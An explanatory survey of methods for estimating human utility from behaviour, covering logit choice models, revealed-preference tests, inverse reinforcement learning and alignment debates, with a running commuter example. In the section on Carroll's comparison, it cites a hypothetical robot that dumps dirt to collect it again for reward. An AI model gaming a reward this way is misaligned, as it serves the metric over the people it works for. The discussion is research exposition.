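# Estimating human utility from behaviour: the methods and the criteria for comparing them

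## What is a utility estimator, and what does it need?

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes a person prefers. Nobody can observe this function directly, but people's choices provide evidence about it. A utility estimator is a procedure that estimates a person's utility function from data about their behaviour. Economists have built estimators to predict what people will buy and how a new tax would affect them. Machine-learning researchers have built them, largely independently, to give robots, route planners and chatbots a goal that matches what people want.

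### Preference, utility and reward

A preference is a comparison between two options. Suppose a person can compare any two options, either preferring one or judging them equally good, and that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. For a finite set of options, these two conditions guarantee that some utility function represents the person's preferences. Many different functions represent the same preferences. If a commuter prefers the train to the car, utilities of 1 for the train and 0 for the car represent this as well as 500 and −3.

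Economists call utility ordinal when only the ranking of options matters, so any rescaling that keeps the order works equally well. Utility is cardinal when the sizes of the gaps between options also matter. Only the zero and the unit of a cardinal scale are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The difference matters once there is risk. Suppose a train always takes 30 minutes and a bus takes either 20 or 45, with even odds. Everyone ranks 20 minutes above 30 and 30 above 45, but that ranking does not settle which to take. The choice depends on whether the commuter minds losing 15 minutes more than they value saving 10. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose choices among gambles obey four consistency axioms acts as if maximising the probability-weighted average of a cardinal utility.

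Machine learning's counterpart of utility is the reward function, which gives a number for each situation and action. These numbers add up over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. For chess, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, though economists also use the word for taxes and regulations. Because rewards accumulate, an action can be worth taking even when its immediate reward is poor. A commuter who buys a monthly rail pass, for example, spends more on the first day but saves money over the month.

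Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that maximises it. Estimating utility is the inverse problem, which starts from behaviour and infers the utilities behind it.

### What people choose and what they experience

The word "utility" has an older meaning that is easy to confuse with this one. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham used it to mean pleasure and pain. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call this experienced utility and distinguish it from decision utility, the weight that an outcome has in a person's choices. They describe a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives a painful shock every time. The patient forgets the shock by the next morning and so shows no preference between the toasters. An estimator working from the patient's choices would assign the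 two toasters equal utilities. Those utilities would predict the patient's choices well but would not help anyone decide which toaster to throw out.

People with ordinary memories show a milder version of the same gap. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 volunteers held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the experimenter let the water warm by one degree. The long trial included all the discomfort of the short one and added more, yet when the volunteers had to choose one of the two to repeat, 69% chose the long one. In a second run with 37 new people, 65% did. Kahneman and colleagues attribute this to people judging a past episode by its worst moment and its end, and paying almost no attention to how long it lasted.

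These are small samples and short, artificial episodes, and the researchers warn against assuming that the exact pattern holds everywhere. They also described a long and a short trial and asked people to choose between the descriptions, and almost everyone avoided the extra pain. The preference for the long trial therefore depended on how people came to the choice, so an estimator would give different answers depending on which of the two choices it used.

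An estimator that works from behaviour therefore recovers decision utility. Treating the result as a measure of welfare requires the further assumption that, in the case at hand, people choose what is good for them. Experienced utility is not necessarily the "real" utility, though. Someone training for a marathon accepts discomfort for the sake of something else, and Kahneman and colleagues say that pleasure and pain are the right measure only where a separate value judgement makes them so.

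### The parts of an estimator

Every estimator has five parts, though in some methods one or two are hard to spot. For example, suppose an analyst wants to know how a commuter who travels to work each morning by train or car weighs time against money.

The analyst first needs data, in this case a log of how long each option would take each morning, its price, and which one the commuter chose. The log has to include the option the commuter turned down, because the analyst can infer little from a choice without knowing what else was available.

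An estimator also needs a set of candidate utility functions. The analyst might consider only functions that assign a fixed utility to each minute and each dollar, which leaves two numbers to estimate. At the other extreme, Rawat and Rust report that a team working on Google Maps fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The choice of candidates limits what the analyst can learn. If the commuter likes the train because it is a good place to read, and no candidate has a term for reading, no amount of data will reveal this. The effect will be attributed to other terms, perhaps making the commuter seem to mind travel time less than they do.

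The third part is a behaviour model, an assumption about how utility leads to action, including how people err. An estimator needs one because utility alone doesn't predict behaviour. If the commuter always takes the better option, we can infer from a single drive that the car was better that day, but if the commuter picks at random, we can infer nothing from a whole year of driving. Economists and machine-learning researchers both have to make such an assumption. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that both fields link behaviour to reward by modelling decisions as the maximisation of reward or utility.

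A fitting rule then picks one of the candidate functions. The most common rule is maximum likelihood, which selects the function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

Last, estimators differ in their output. Many return one utility function, while others return a probability distribution over functions. Rawat and Rust trace the use of distributions in machine learning to Ramachandran and Amir, who in 2007 started from a prior (a distribution that expresses the analyst's beliefs before seeing the data) and updated it on the observed actions. A distribution is harder to compute and use, but it shows how much uncertainty remains. After three mornings, "somewhere between $5 and $60 an hour" describes what we know about the value of the commuter's time more accurately than "$20".

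### The logit choice rule

One behaviour model turns up in nearly every branch of the subject. Economists know it as the logit rule and machine-learning researchers as softmax or Boltzmann rationality; for choices between two options it is also the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to the exponential of its utility:

P(option) = exp(β × utility of the option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × utility) over all the options

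Suppose the commuter's utility falls by 0.1 for each minute of travel and by 0.3 for each dollar spent. The train takes 30 minutes and costs $4, so its utility is −3.0 − 1.2 = −4.2. The car takes 20 minutes and costs $9, so its utility is −2.0 − 2.7 = −4.7. With β equal to 1, the exponentials are about 0.0150 and 0.0091. The train's share of their sum is 62%, which is the probability that the commuter takes the train on a given morning.

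The two weights also imply a dollar value for the commuter's time. Each minute of travel lowers the commuter's utility by 0.1 units and each dollar spent lowers it by 0.3, so a minute is worth a third of a dollar and an hour is worth $20. The car saves ten minutes for an extra $5, or $30 an hour, which is more than the commuter's time is worth, so the train has the higher utility. Transport planners make the same calculation for real travellers. The textbook chapter *Data Assembly and Estimation of Simple Multinomial Logit Models* fits a logit model to journeys to work in the San Francisco Bay Region and derives values of time from it.

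The number β sets how closely choices follow utility. At β = 0 the commuter takes the train half the time. At β = 2 the train's share rises to 73%, and at β = 10 it passes 99%. Only the product of β and the utilities enters the formula, so doubling every utility and halving β has no observable effect. Analysts therefore often fix β at 1, and the estimated weights then include its effect. This doesn't change the value of time, which is a ratio of two weights, because β multiplies both and cancels out.

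A commuter who took the better option every morning would reveal only a ranking of the options. Inconsistent choices also show how far apart the options are in utility. Under the logit rule, the log odds of taking the train rather than the car equal β times the gap in utility. This product is about 0.5 for someone who takes the train 62% of the time and about 4.6 for someone who takes it 99% of the time. The noise in people's choices therefore turns an ordinal scale into a cardinal one, provided that the noise has the form the rule assumes.

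The noise in the logit rule has been explained in three ways. In the standard derivation in economics, the commuter makes no mistakes. Each morning, things that the analyst cannot see (rain, a heavy bag, a friend on the 8:15) add a random amount to the utility of each option, and the commuter picks the better one. If those random amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the result is exactly the logit rule, and 1/β measures how widely the amounts spread. Ramachandran and Amir used the same formula in machine learning but, on Rawat and Rust's reading, treated the randomness as error by the person choosing. In a third account, also from machine learning, the person prefers to vary their behaviour. Rawat and Rust, writing as economists, find it hard to see why anyone would have this preference.

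The choice of story makes no difference to the predicted share of train mornings, since the weights, the β and the recorded behaviour are the same in both cases, but it makes a large difference to what helps the commuter. If the car mornings are slips, an assistant that books the train every day saves the commuter the equivalent of about 63 cents a morning on average. If the car mornings have good reasons that the log does not record, the same assistant costs the commuter about $1.58 a morning, by the formula Rawat and Rust give for the average value of a free choice.

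### Where the methods came from

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of demand on observed choices, an approach now called revealed preference. If someone buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another, they have revealed that they prefer the first. Samuelson assumed that consumers were perfectly consistent. Random utility models allow the same person to choose differently on different days, and in 1973 Daniel McFadden turned the logit version into a practical statistical tool. John Rust extended it in 1987 to decisions that unfold over time. In computer science, Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, which is to infer a reward function from a sequence of actions, in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*,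 and found that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. They assumed that the behaviour was optimal. Later researchers relaxed this assumption and arrived at the logit formula, which economists had been using for decades.

Economics and reinforcement learning came to utility estimation for different reasons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes economics as a culture of inference, which tries to understand the world, and reinforcement learning as a culture of control, which tries to act in it. Reinforcement learning engineers usually take the objective as given. That works for chess but much less well for a robot that has to clean a table, because nobody knows how to write down the reward for a clean table without leaving something out. Estimating the reward from people's behaviour is a way around this problem, and it can help at scale.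 Rawat and Rust report that the Google Maps estimate improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

Some AI researchers want to use utility estimates for more than forecasting. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that an autonomous system needs to align its values with those of the people around it if it is to help them without posing unwarranted risks. The paper models this as a game in which human and robot both earn the human's reward, but the robot does not know at first what that reward is. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* explains why copying people would not be enough. A system that imitates human behaviour can at best match human performance, whereas one that knows what people were trying to achieve could do better. But doing better requires a good model of the mistakes people make, as the essay's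 author concedes in the discussion beneath it. Success therefore depends mostly on the behaviour model, which is only a technical convenience when the task is to forecast train journeys.

The main families of method differ in how well they capture one individual, how accurate they are, how far people can understand them and how reliably they hold up:

- Revealed-preference tests check whether a set of choices is consistent with any utility function, and construct one if it is.
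- Discrete choice models fit the weights in a utility formula to many separate choices, usually with the logit rule.
- Elicitation methods put chosen questions to a person and learn from the answers.
- Inverse reinforcement learning, along with its economic twin, dynamic discrete choice, infers a reward function from sequences of actions.
- Reward models are neural networks that developers train on human comparisons, so that the network can score outputs or behaviour.
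- Language models can predict a person's preferences from a written description or a record of earlier choices.

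## What should a good estimator do?

People mostly want personalisation, accuracy, interpretability and reliability from a utility estimator. These terms are vague without tests, so this section describes a test for each, using the example of the commuter who chooses between train and car.

Personalisation is how well an estimate captures a particular person rather than the average person. To test it, an analyst can fit one utility function to one commuter's log and another to the pooled logs of a thousand commuters, then compare how well each predicts that commuter's choices on mornings left out of both fits. If the pooled function predicts them just as well, the personal one adds nothing.

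Accuracy is how close an estimate comes to the person's utility function. Nobody can check that directly, so analysts usually check how well the estimate predicts choices it was not fitted to. (Economists also measure a model's completeness, the share of the predictable variation it captures, and its restrictiveness, how much conceivable behaviour it rules out.) But an estimate can predict well and still be inaccurate. If a commuter drives every Friday out of habit and regrets it, an estimator that treats the habit as a liking for Friday driving will predict the driving correctly but get the commuter's utility function wrong. Analysts can instead test an estimator by simulation. They write down a utility function, generate artificial choices from it and see whether the estimator recovers it. This tests accuracy directly, but only for people who behave as the simulation assumes.

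Interpretability is how far people can understand an estimate, predict its rankings and correct it. An experimenter can show people the estimate, ask them which option it ranks higher in new cases, and count the right answers. The experimenter can also plant an error, such as making a higher ticket price increase the estimated utility, and see whether anyone finds and fixes it.

An estimate is reliable if it stays accurate when the estimation is repeated, as time passes, in new situations and when someone acts on it. To test the first three, the analyst can estimate the commuter's value of time separately from odd and even days and compare the results, repeat the estimation a year later, and check it again when the city opens a tram line. To test the fourth, the analyst can let an assistant book the commuter's travel using the estimate and measure the regret, which is the value lost compared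 with booking by the true utility function. The analyst can measure regret exactly only in a simulation, where the true utility function is known.

Published lists of criteria differ quite a lot, mainly because they were written to judge different things. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) sets six criteria for anything developers use to steer an AI model. For example, it should be fine-grained, generalise to situations no human has faced, and keep improving as more people contribute. In *Appraising patient preference methods for decision-making in the medical product lifecycle*, Whichello, Levitan and colleagues (2020) started from 35 criteria for studies of what patients want.

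### Sotala's eight desiderata

In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed that an AI should take the action with the highest average value across many possible utility functions, weighting each function by its probability. Kaj Sotala (2015), in *Desiderata for a model of human values*, objected that this gives neither the AI nor its builders any way to judge whether a candidate function is correct. Sotala listed eight properties that a model of one person's values should have, and applied the list to the only proposal for such a model that Sotala knew of.

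That proposal came from Sezener (2015), in *Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design*. Sezener models a person as two computer programs. The reward program takes in everything the person has observed so far and gives out rewards. The agent program takes in the rewards and observations and gives out actions. An onlooker has a record of the observations and actions but not of the rewards. The estimator goes through every possible pair of programs, discards the pairs whose actions differ from the recorded ones, and gives each surviving pair a weight:

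weight of a pair = 2^−(length of reward program + length of agent program)

Lengths are in bits, so a pair totalling 300 bits gets 1,024 times the weight of one totalling 310. This preference for short programs comes from Ray Solomonoff's universal prior. To score one reward program, the estimator adds up the weights of all the surviving pairs that contain it. It then divides that score by the total for all reward programs to get a probability.

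The method assumes very little. The person need not act optimally or see the whole environment, and the environment need not stay the same. But nobody can run it, because there are infinitely many programs to try and some never finish. Sezener suggests approximating the sum or using a different measure of complexity.

| Desideratum | Sotala's verdict on Sezener's proposal |
|---|---|
| Useful for AI safety engineering | Yes, if the model is correct; the equation is incomputable, but approximations may be possible |
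| Psychologically realistic | Doubtful: the brain seems to have several valuation systems, though a single reward could stand for their combined output |
| Testable | No, too general as it stands |
| Functional (explains how values drive behaviour) | Arguably no: the reward function is a black box |
| Integrated with existing theories | Not yet, though theories could fill in the box |
| Suited to internal conflicts and higher-order desires | No: a single reward seems to leave no room for conflict |
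| Suited to changing values | No: the reward function seems fixed |
| Suited to generalising from existing values to new ones | No obvious way to do it |

So the proposal clearly met only one desideratum, and only conditionally. The verdict on changing values looks too harsh. Sezener's reward program is fixed, but it takes the person's whole history as input, so the reward for the same event can differ from one year to the next. The proposal does lack an account of how values change, which Sotala wanted so that an AI could warn people about things their future selves would regret. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann exposed a more serious problem by proving that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to separate what people want from the mistakes they make.

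Lastly, a good estimator should predict what people will value in new situations. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) illustrates this with a legal example from Lawrence Lessig. American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land, without limit. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress declared the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Landowners lost little, and everyone gained air travel. Anyone trying to predict that compromise would need to know why people value owning land, and a utility function fitted to behaviour from before the aeroplane does not contain those reasons. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls this the value generalization problem. It proposes that human values have a rational structure, so an estimator can infer some of them from others as well as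 from behaviour. For example, someone who wants a quiet street because they sleep badly would probably also want thick curtains.

Sotala acknowledged drawing up the list with an alternative theory already in mind. According to that theory, set out in the 2016 paper, values are concepts that the brain has come to associate with reward, and good or bad feelings attached to those concepts carry the value. That may be why the list gives so much weight to fit with psychology, while none of its criteria cover how much data an estimator needs or whose time it takes up.

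### Carroll's comparison

The survey *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (Carroll, 2018) focuses on those practical questions, comparing methods by their training signal, their assumptions about the human, their output and how well they scale.

The training signal is whatever the person supplies. Inverse reinforcement learning needs demonstrations, which people cannot always give. Nobody can demonstrate how a robot with ten arms should move, but people may still be able to watch two of its attempts and say which was better. For these comparisons, each clip has to be long enough to show whether the robot is pursuing a long-term goal. In a third method, inverse reward design, a person writes a reward function for some training environments, and the machine treats it as evidence about what the person wants elsewhere.

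All three methods assume that the person is nearly optimal, with errors that follow the logit rule. One applies this assumption to demonstrating, another to comparing and the third to writing down a reward. Carroll traces most of the problems in the surveyed methods to such assumptions.

Human time is the main limit on scaling comparisons. Inverse reward design had at that point worked only in simple grid worlds.

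An estimator can output a reward function or a policy, and Carroll gives several reasons to prefer the reward function. It is a more compact statement of the goal, so it should carry over better to new environments. People can inspect it more easily than a black-box policy. A machine that copies behaviour struggles to surpass the person it learned from, and it picks up habits that make no sense for it, such as wanting coffee in the morning. Sezener adds that a reward function is easier to edit. Before giving a person's values to a robot, an engineer could delete the value placed on eating and keep the value placed on feeding people.

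However, a machine that maximises a learned reward can amplify small errors in that reward until they become catastrophic. By contrast, a robot that imitates a slightly careless cleaner will be only slightly careless. Carroll illustrates a badly chosen reward with a robot that earns points for collecting dirt, so it dumps the dirt and collects it again. Carroll therefore judges reward learning more vulnerable than imitation to a wrong model of the human.

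### What makes the problem hard

Six difficulties come up whichever list one uses:

- Behaviour is ambiguous. Someone buys ten apples and then two oranges. Perhaps they like apples more. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that the purchases fit equally well with a utility of 1 for buying exactly those fruits in that order.
- People make systematic errors. In an experiment that Sotala describes, children see a tray of five treats and a tray of two, and know that they will get the tray they do not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five anyway. Under the logit rule, a child who does this most of the time appears to prefer fewer treats.
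- People contradict themselves. A drug addict may want the drug and also want not to want it.
- People differ. Training teaches nurses to put more weight on holistic care and physicians to put more on accurate diagnosis, and an estimate from their pooled answers may describe neither group.
- People change, and the estimator can be part of the cause: *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction with an AI system helps to construct the preferences it seems to reveal.
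- Nobody can see the truth. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. An analyst who has modelled someone's mistakes has, as Carroll notes, no way to check that the model is correct.

### How the criteria conflict

The commuter's two weights, one for minutes and one for dollars, are easy to interpret. They imply that an hour is worth $20. A more flexible function could also include rain, tiredness, having a good book, and how much more each of these matters on Fridays. It might predict better, but few people could tell what it implies by looking at it, and nobody can read through the 360 million parameters of the Google Maps estimate. A flexible function also needs more data, and one person supplies data slowly. After three mornings, a function fitted only to this commuter will change a lot with each new choice, while one fitted to everybody will be stable but may be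 wrong about this commuter.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a similar tension in any representation of preferences. The most expressive option would be a list of comparisons between entire possible histories of the universe. It could record any preference, but it would be impossibly long and give almost no guidance on choices not already listed. Utility functions are useful largely because they are compact. The criteria do not always conflict, though. If Carroll is right, reward functions are easier to inspect than policies and also transfer better to new situations.

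How much each criterion should count depends on what the estimate is for. Whichello and colleagues weighted the criteria for use in medicine. They asked 54 people with experience of patient-preference studies to rank the 35 criteria, then asked 85 people (some of them from the first group) to compare the criteria that remained in pairs. They used these comparisons to give each criterion a percentage weight. Seventeen experts helped judge which criteria each of 33 methods met, and a method's score was the sum of the weights of those criteria.

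The participants did this for several stages in the life of a drug. For a company deciding privately whether to continue developing a drug whose mechanism it understood, cost carried 12% of the weight and measuring differences between patients carried 7%. For evidence going to regulators after the main trials, measuring differences rose to 13%, and cost had ranked so low that the researchers left it out. Exploring patients' reasons in detail mattered more in the early stages. Whichello and colleagues warn against comparing weights too closely across stages, because the number of criteria varied, and few participants were regulators. The pairwise technique that produced the weights, the analytic hierarchy process, is itself a way of eliciting preferences. It was also one of the 33 methods under review, and it came out among the 13 most promising.

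### Can one number carry human values?

All these criteria assume there is a utility function to estimate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute this. They imagine someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may find neither option better and yet not regard them as equal. If the options were equal, slightly improving one, say with a nicer flat, would make the person prefer it. If they still prefer neither, they have what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a preferential gap. No utility function can represent this gap, because it would have to give the two options equal numbers, and any improvement to one would then break the tie.

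Most data cannot reveal gaps in a person's preferences, because the person has to pick something. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes this point about the comparisons that developers use to align AI systems, and adds that forcing a choice can make a fully rational person look error-prone. If someone is torn between two options and picks differently each time, the logit rule assigns the options nearly equal utilities. There is some evidence that the gaps are real. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reports that about half the participants in experiments by Cettolin and Riedl chose in ways that standard models of rational preference do not allow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the same work as showing that people have incomplete preferences, and conclude that a utility function is at best an approximation.

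Their second complaint is that a utility function records how much someone prefers an option but not why. They suggest modelling a decision in three steps. The person evaluates the options separately on each value, such as honesty or helpfulness, then weighs the values against one another where possible, and then decides. Keeping a separate score for each value, or a range instead of a single number, allows for cases where the person cannot rank the options. *The Specification Trap* (2025) accepts that this is an improvement but objects that a system still has to act, and the separate scores do not determine which value takes priority. Sometimes the system may not need to set a priority. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) models someone torn between compassion and honesty who can consider more specific versions of each option. If a gentler way of telling the truth is better on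 both values, there is no need to trade one off against the other.

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, agrees that human values are a mess but still wants to construct a utility function from them. He explained how in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). The procedure starts with partial preferences, which are judgements that people make inside small mental models. For example, someone going to the cinema would rather bring a friend, and considers almost nothing else in making that judgement. The procedure would identify these judgements and how strongly the person holds them, then combine them into one function. By default it adds up preferences about the world. It combines preferences about the person's own identity more cautiously, so that none of them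 is compromised too much. Preferences about preferences, such as wishing to care more about the long term, can change the weights. Armstrong aims for an adequate result rather than an ideal one, because any such procedure involves many choices that no fact about the person settles.

The argument for ending up with a utility function is stability. A person without one might trade chocolate mousse for cherry pie and cherry for maple, and what they end up with depends on the order of the offers. Armstrong expects pressure towards consistency to push people into having utility functions eventually, through a process nobody controls, and would rather construct one deliberately. Armstrong also thinks this loses nothing in theory, since a complicated enough function can capture almost any preferences, even ones that depend on the order in which things happen.

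This reply answers some objections better than others. A function that covers whole histories can represent the wish to keep a promise, which is difficult to do with a simple sum of rewards. But it also brings back the problem of the apples and oranges, because the more such functions are allowed, the harder it is to tell them apart from behaviour. It also fills gaps in a person's preferences by choosing an answer rather than discovering one the person already had. Armstrong comes close to conceding this in the interview, where he singles out underdefined values as the hard kind of messiness, since people have no preferences about situations they have never considered. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that rational agents need utility functions to avoid exploitation. Someone with gaps in their preferences can protect themselves by refusing any trade that leaves them with something worse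 than an option they have already given up.

The two sides disagree less about narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned reward functions where people are willing to put their values on one scale. Commuters trade minutes against dollars, so they have an exchange rate that an estimator can find, but someone deciding whether to emigrate may not have one.

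## How is utility estimated from separate choices?

The simplest data for estimating utility is a list of separate choices, where what someone picks today doesn't affect what they can pick tomorrow. Revealed-preference tests, discrete choice models and elicitation all use this kind of data.

### Testing purchases for consistency

Suppose the commuter spends $10 a week at the station café, all of it on coffee and pastries. In week 1 a coffee costs $1 and a pastry $2, and the commuter buys 8 coffees and 1 pastry. In week 2 a coffee costs $2 and a pastry $1, and the commuter buys 4 coffees and 2 pastries.

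At week 1 prices, the week 2 basket would have cost $8. The commuter could have bought it and kept $2, but bought the week 1 basket instead, which reveals a preference for that basket. The week 2 purchase is consistent with this preference because the week 1 basket would have cost $17 at week 2 prices, more than the commuter could afford.

Suppose instead that the commuter had bought 2 coffees and 4 pastries in week 1, again for $10. The week 2 basket would still have cost $8 that week, so the choice again reveals a preference for the week 1 basket. But 2 coffees and 4 pastries would also have cost $8 in week 2, so the commuter's choice that week reveals the opposite preference. In both weeks the commuter bought more of whichever item was more expensive, and no utility function that increases with coffee and pastries can explain both choices.

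The general condition is the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, which covers chains of choices of any length. Suppose someone bought basket A when they could afford B, bought B when they could afford C, and so on down to Z. GARP requires that A cost at least as much as Z when they bought Z.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that GARP is exactly the right condition. Some increasing utility function explains a finite list of purchases if the list satisfies GARP, and none does if it doesn't. The theorem also gives a way to construct the function, which Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, sets out. For each purchase k, the analyst looks for a utility level u(k) and a positive number λ(k), the value of an extra dollar at that point. For every pair of purchases k and s, the numbers must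 satisfy

u(s) − u(k) ≤ λ(k) × (cost of basket s at the prices of k − cost of basket k at the prices of k)

For the consistent commuter, we can set both λs to 1. Week 1's prices then require u(2) − u(1) to be at most 8 − 10 = −2, and week 2's prices require u(1) − u(2) to be at most 17 − 10 = 7. So the week 1 basket's utility must be between 2 and 7 higher than the week 2 basket's. For the inconsistent commuter, both upper limits are negative, so each basket would need a higher utility than the other, and no solution exists.

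The analyst can use the same numbers to calculate the utility of baskets that the commuter never bought. For each purchase k, the analyst takes u(k) and adds λ(k) times the difference between the new basket's cost at that purchase's prices and what the commuter spent. The smallest of the results is the new basket's utility. Suppose the new basket is 5 coffees and 3 pastries, which would have cost $11 in week 1 and $13 in week 2. If u(1) is 4 and u(2) is 0, its utility is the smaller of 4 + 1 and 0 + 3, which is 3. That is less than the week 1 basket's utility of 4. If u(1) is 2 instead, the new basket's utility is still 3, which is now higher than the week 1 basket's. Both utility functions fit the purchases perfectly, but they rank the two baskets differently.

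Krishnamurthy therefore considers a single best-fitting function of little use here and recommends keeping all the functions that fit, a set that yields a range of predictions and narrows with more purchases. *Recovering utility* (2023) shows when an estimate from enough choices is guaranteed to be close to the person's utility function, and how many choices are needed for a given precision. Its results also cover people who sometimes deviate from their preferences at random.

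Some features of a utility function can't be inferred from any finite list of purchases on ordinary budgets. If some increasing utility function fits the purchases, a concave one does too. With a concave function, each extra unit of a single good adds no more utility than the one before. The purchases therefore can't show whether the commuter enjoys the fifth coffee more than the fourth.

Krishnamurthy gives a method for running the test whose number of steps grows with the cube of the number of purchases, which is manageable for thousands of them. Krishnamurthy's main application is to an adversary's radar rather than shoppers, with a drone's manoeuvres in place of prices and the radar's responses in place of purchases. Passing the test would suggest that the radar is maximising something, and the construction would then help predict what it will do next.

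A single inconsistency is enough to fail GARP, so economists also measure how bad a failure is. Afriat's efficiency index does this by ignoring small savings. At a level of 0.9, a purchase reveals a preference only over baskets that would have cost no more than 90% of what the person spent. The index is the highest level at which the contradictions disappear. The inconsistent commuter passed up an $8 basket twice while spending $10, so their index is 0.8. One common reading is that they wasted as much as 20% of their money. If the rejected baskets had cost $9.90, the index would be 0.99, and we could attribute the contradiction to carelessness.

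A perfect score may only mean the test was easy. If the commuter divided each week's $10 between coffee and pastries at random, with every division equally likely and fractions of a pastry allowed, they would still pass eight times out of nine. More purchases, at more varied prices, make the test harder to pass by luck. When someone fails, the index doesn't show which purchase was the mistake.

### Fitting weights to choice frequencies

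Discrete choice models are based on random utility, so they don't require the commuter to be consistent. Under the logit rule, the log odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference in their utilities, so an analyst can estimate the weights behind the choices from how often the commuter chooses each option. These weights are a, the utility lost per minute, and b, the utility lost per dollar.

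The train is 10 minutes slower than the car and $5 cheaper, and the commuter takes it on 62% of mornings. The log odds of 62% are about 0.5, so

−10a + 5b = 0.5

One equation can't determine two weights. It holds for a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, which makes an hour worth $20, but also for a = 0 and b = 0.1, which makes it worth nothing. If the train is always 10 minutes slower and $5 cheaper, another ten years of mornings won't help. We need a choice with a different trade-off. Suppose that when the car is in the garage, the commuter chooses between the train and a bus that takes 50 minutes and costs $2, and picks the train 80% of the time. The log odds of 80% are about 1.4, and the train is 20 minutes faster and $2 dearer, so

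20a − 2b = 1.4

Together the equations give a = 0.1 and b = 0.3. We can use these values to predict a choice we haven't seen, between the car and the bus. The car's utility is 0.9 higher, so the commuter should take it about 71% of the time. If they actually take it 40% of the time, something is wrong with the formula.

The observed percentages are uncertain. If the 62% comes from 31 train rides in 50 mornings, chance could easily have made it 55% or 69%. With the bus figure unchanged, the estimated value of an hour would be about $25 at 55% and about $17 at 69%.

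With more than two kinds of choice, usually no pair of weights reproduces every percentage exactly, so the analyst uses maximum likelihood. For any candidate weights, the logit rule gives a probability for each recorded choice, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole record. Suppose the record is train, train, car. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, its probability is 0.62 × 0.62 × 0.38, or about 15%. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.3, the train's probability falls to 18% and the record's to about 3%, so these weights fit worse. A computer searches for the weights that make the record most probable. When utility is a weighted sum, the record's probability has no lower peaks where the search could get stuck.

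Koyejo points out in *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, that this is ordinary logistic regression. For more complicated utility functions, analysts use general-purpose machine-learning methods to fit the model, but this requires more data. Koyejo also notes that most machine-learning applications pool everyone's choices, so the weights describe an average person. If the random part of utility follows a normal distribution instead of a Gumbel one, the result is the probit model, which usually gives similar predictions for two options.

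### Adding a new option

Under the logit rule, the odds between two options depend only on the utilities of those two. The train is about 1.65 times as likely to be chosen as the car, whether or not there is also a bus. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The property makes forecasting easy, because an analyst who knows the price and travel time of a planned service can compute its utility and add it to the formula. Daniel McFadden used a choice model to predict demand for BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, before it opened.

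The property fails when a new option closely resembles an old one. Suppose a second company starts running trains on the commuter's line, at the same speed and price. The logit rule now predicts that the commuter will take each company's train on about 38% of mornings and drive on 23%. But a commuter who doesn't care which company runs the train has gained nothing, and would presumably still drive on 38% of mornings, about 15 percentage points more than the rule predicts.

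The problem comes from assuming that each option's random part varies independently. But a heavy bag that puts the commuter off one train will put them off the other too. Koyejo's remedy is a joint distribution that allows the random parts to be correlated. Another common remedy, the nested logit model, groups similar options, so that the commuter in effect chooses between rail and car and then between rail companies. Either way, the analyst has to decide which options are alike or estimate this from more data. Letting tastes vary between people also relaxes the property for the population.

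None of these repairs can explain why a new option sometimes makes an old one more popular. In any random utility model, adding an option cannot make an existing one more likely to be chosen, provided the utilities of the existing options stay the same. People sometimes break this rule, for example when a poor third option makes one of the original two look better by comparison.

### Choosing the next question

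An analyst working from a log of past choices can't control which choices it contains. Koyejo notes that real choices can be more accurate than answers to hypothetical questions, but they may not cover the cases the analyst cares about. The analyst can cover those cases by asking questions, but only as many as the person is willing to answer.

In a standard gamble, a person chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, the gamble has utility p, so each choice shows whether the certain outcome's utility is above or below p. *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty* (Hines, 2011) gives the example of the University of Waterloo's used bookstore, which might offer a student $30 for a book now or $80 if it sells. If a student thinks the book has a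 70% chance of selling and takes the $30, then $30 has a utility of at least 0.7 for them, on a scale where no money is 0 and $80 is 1.

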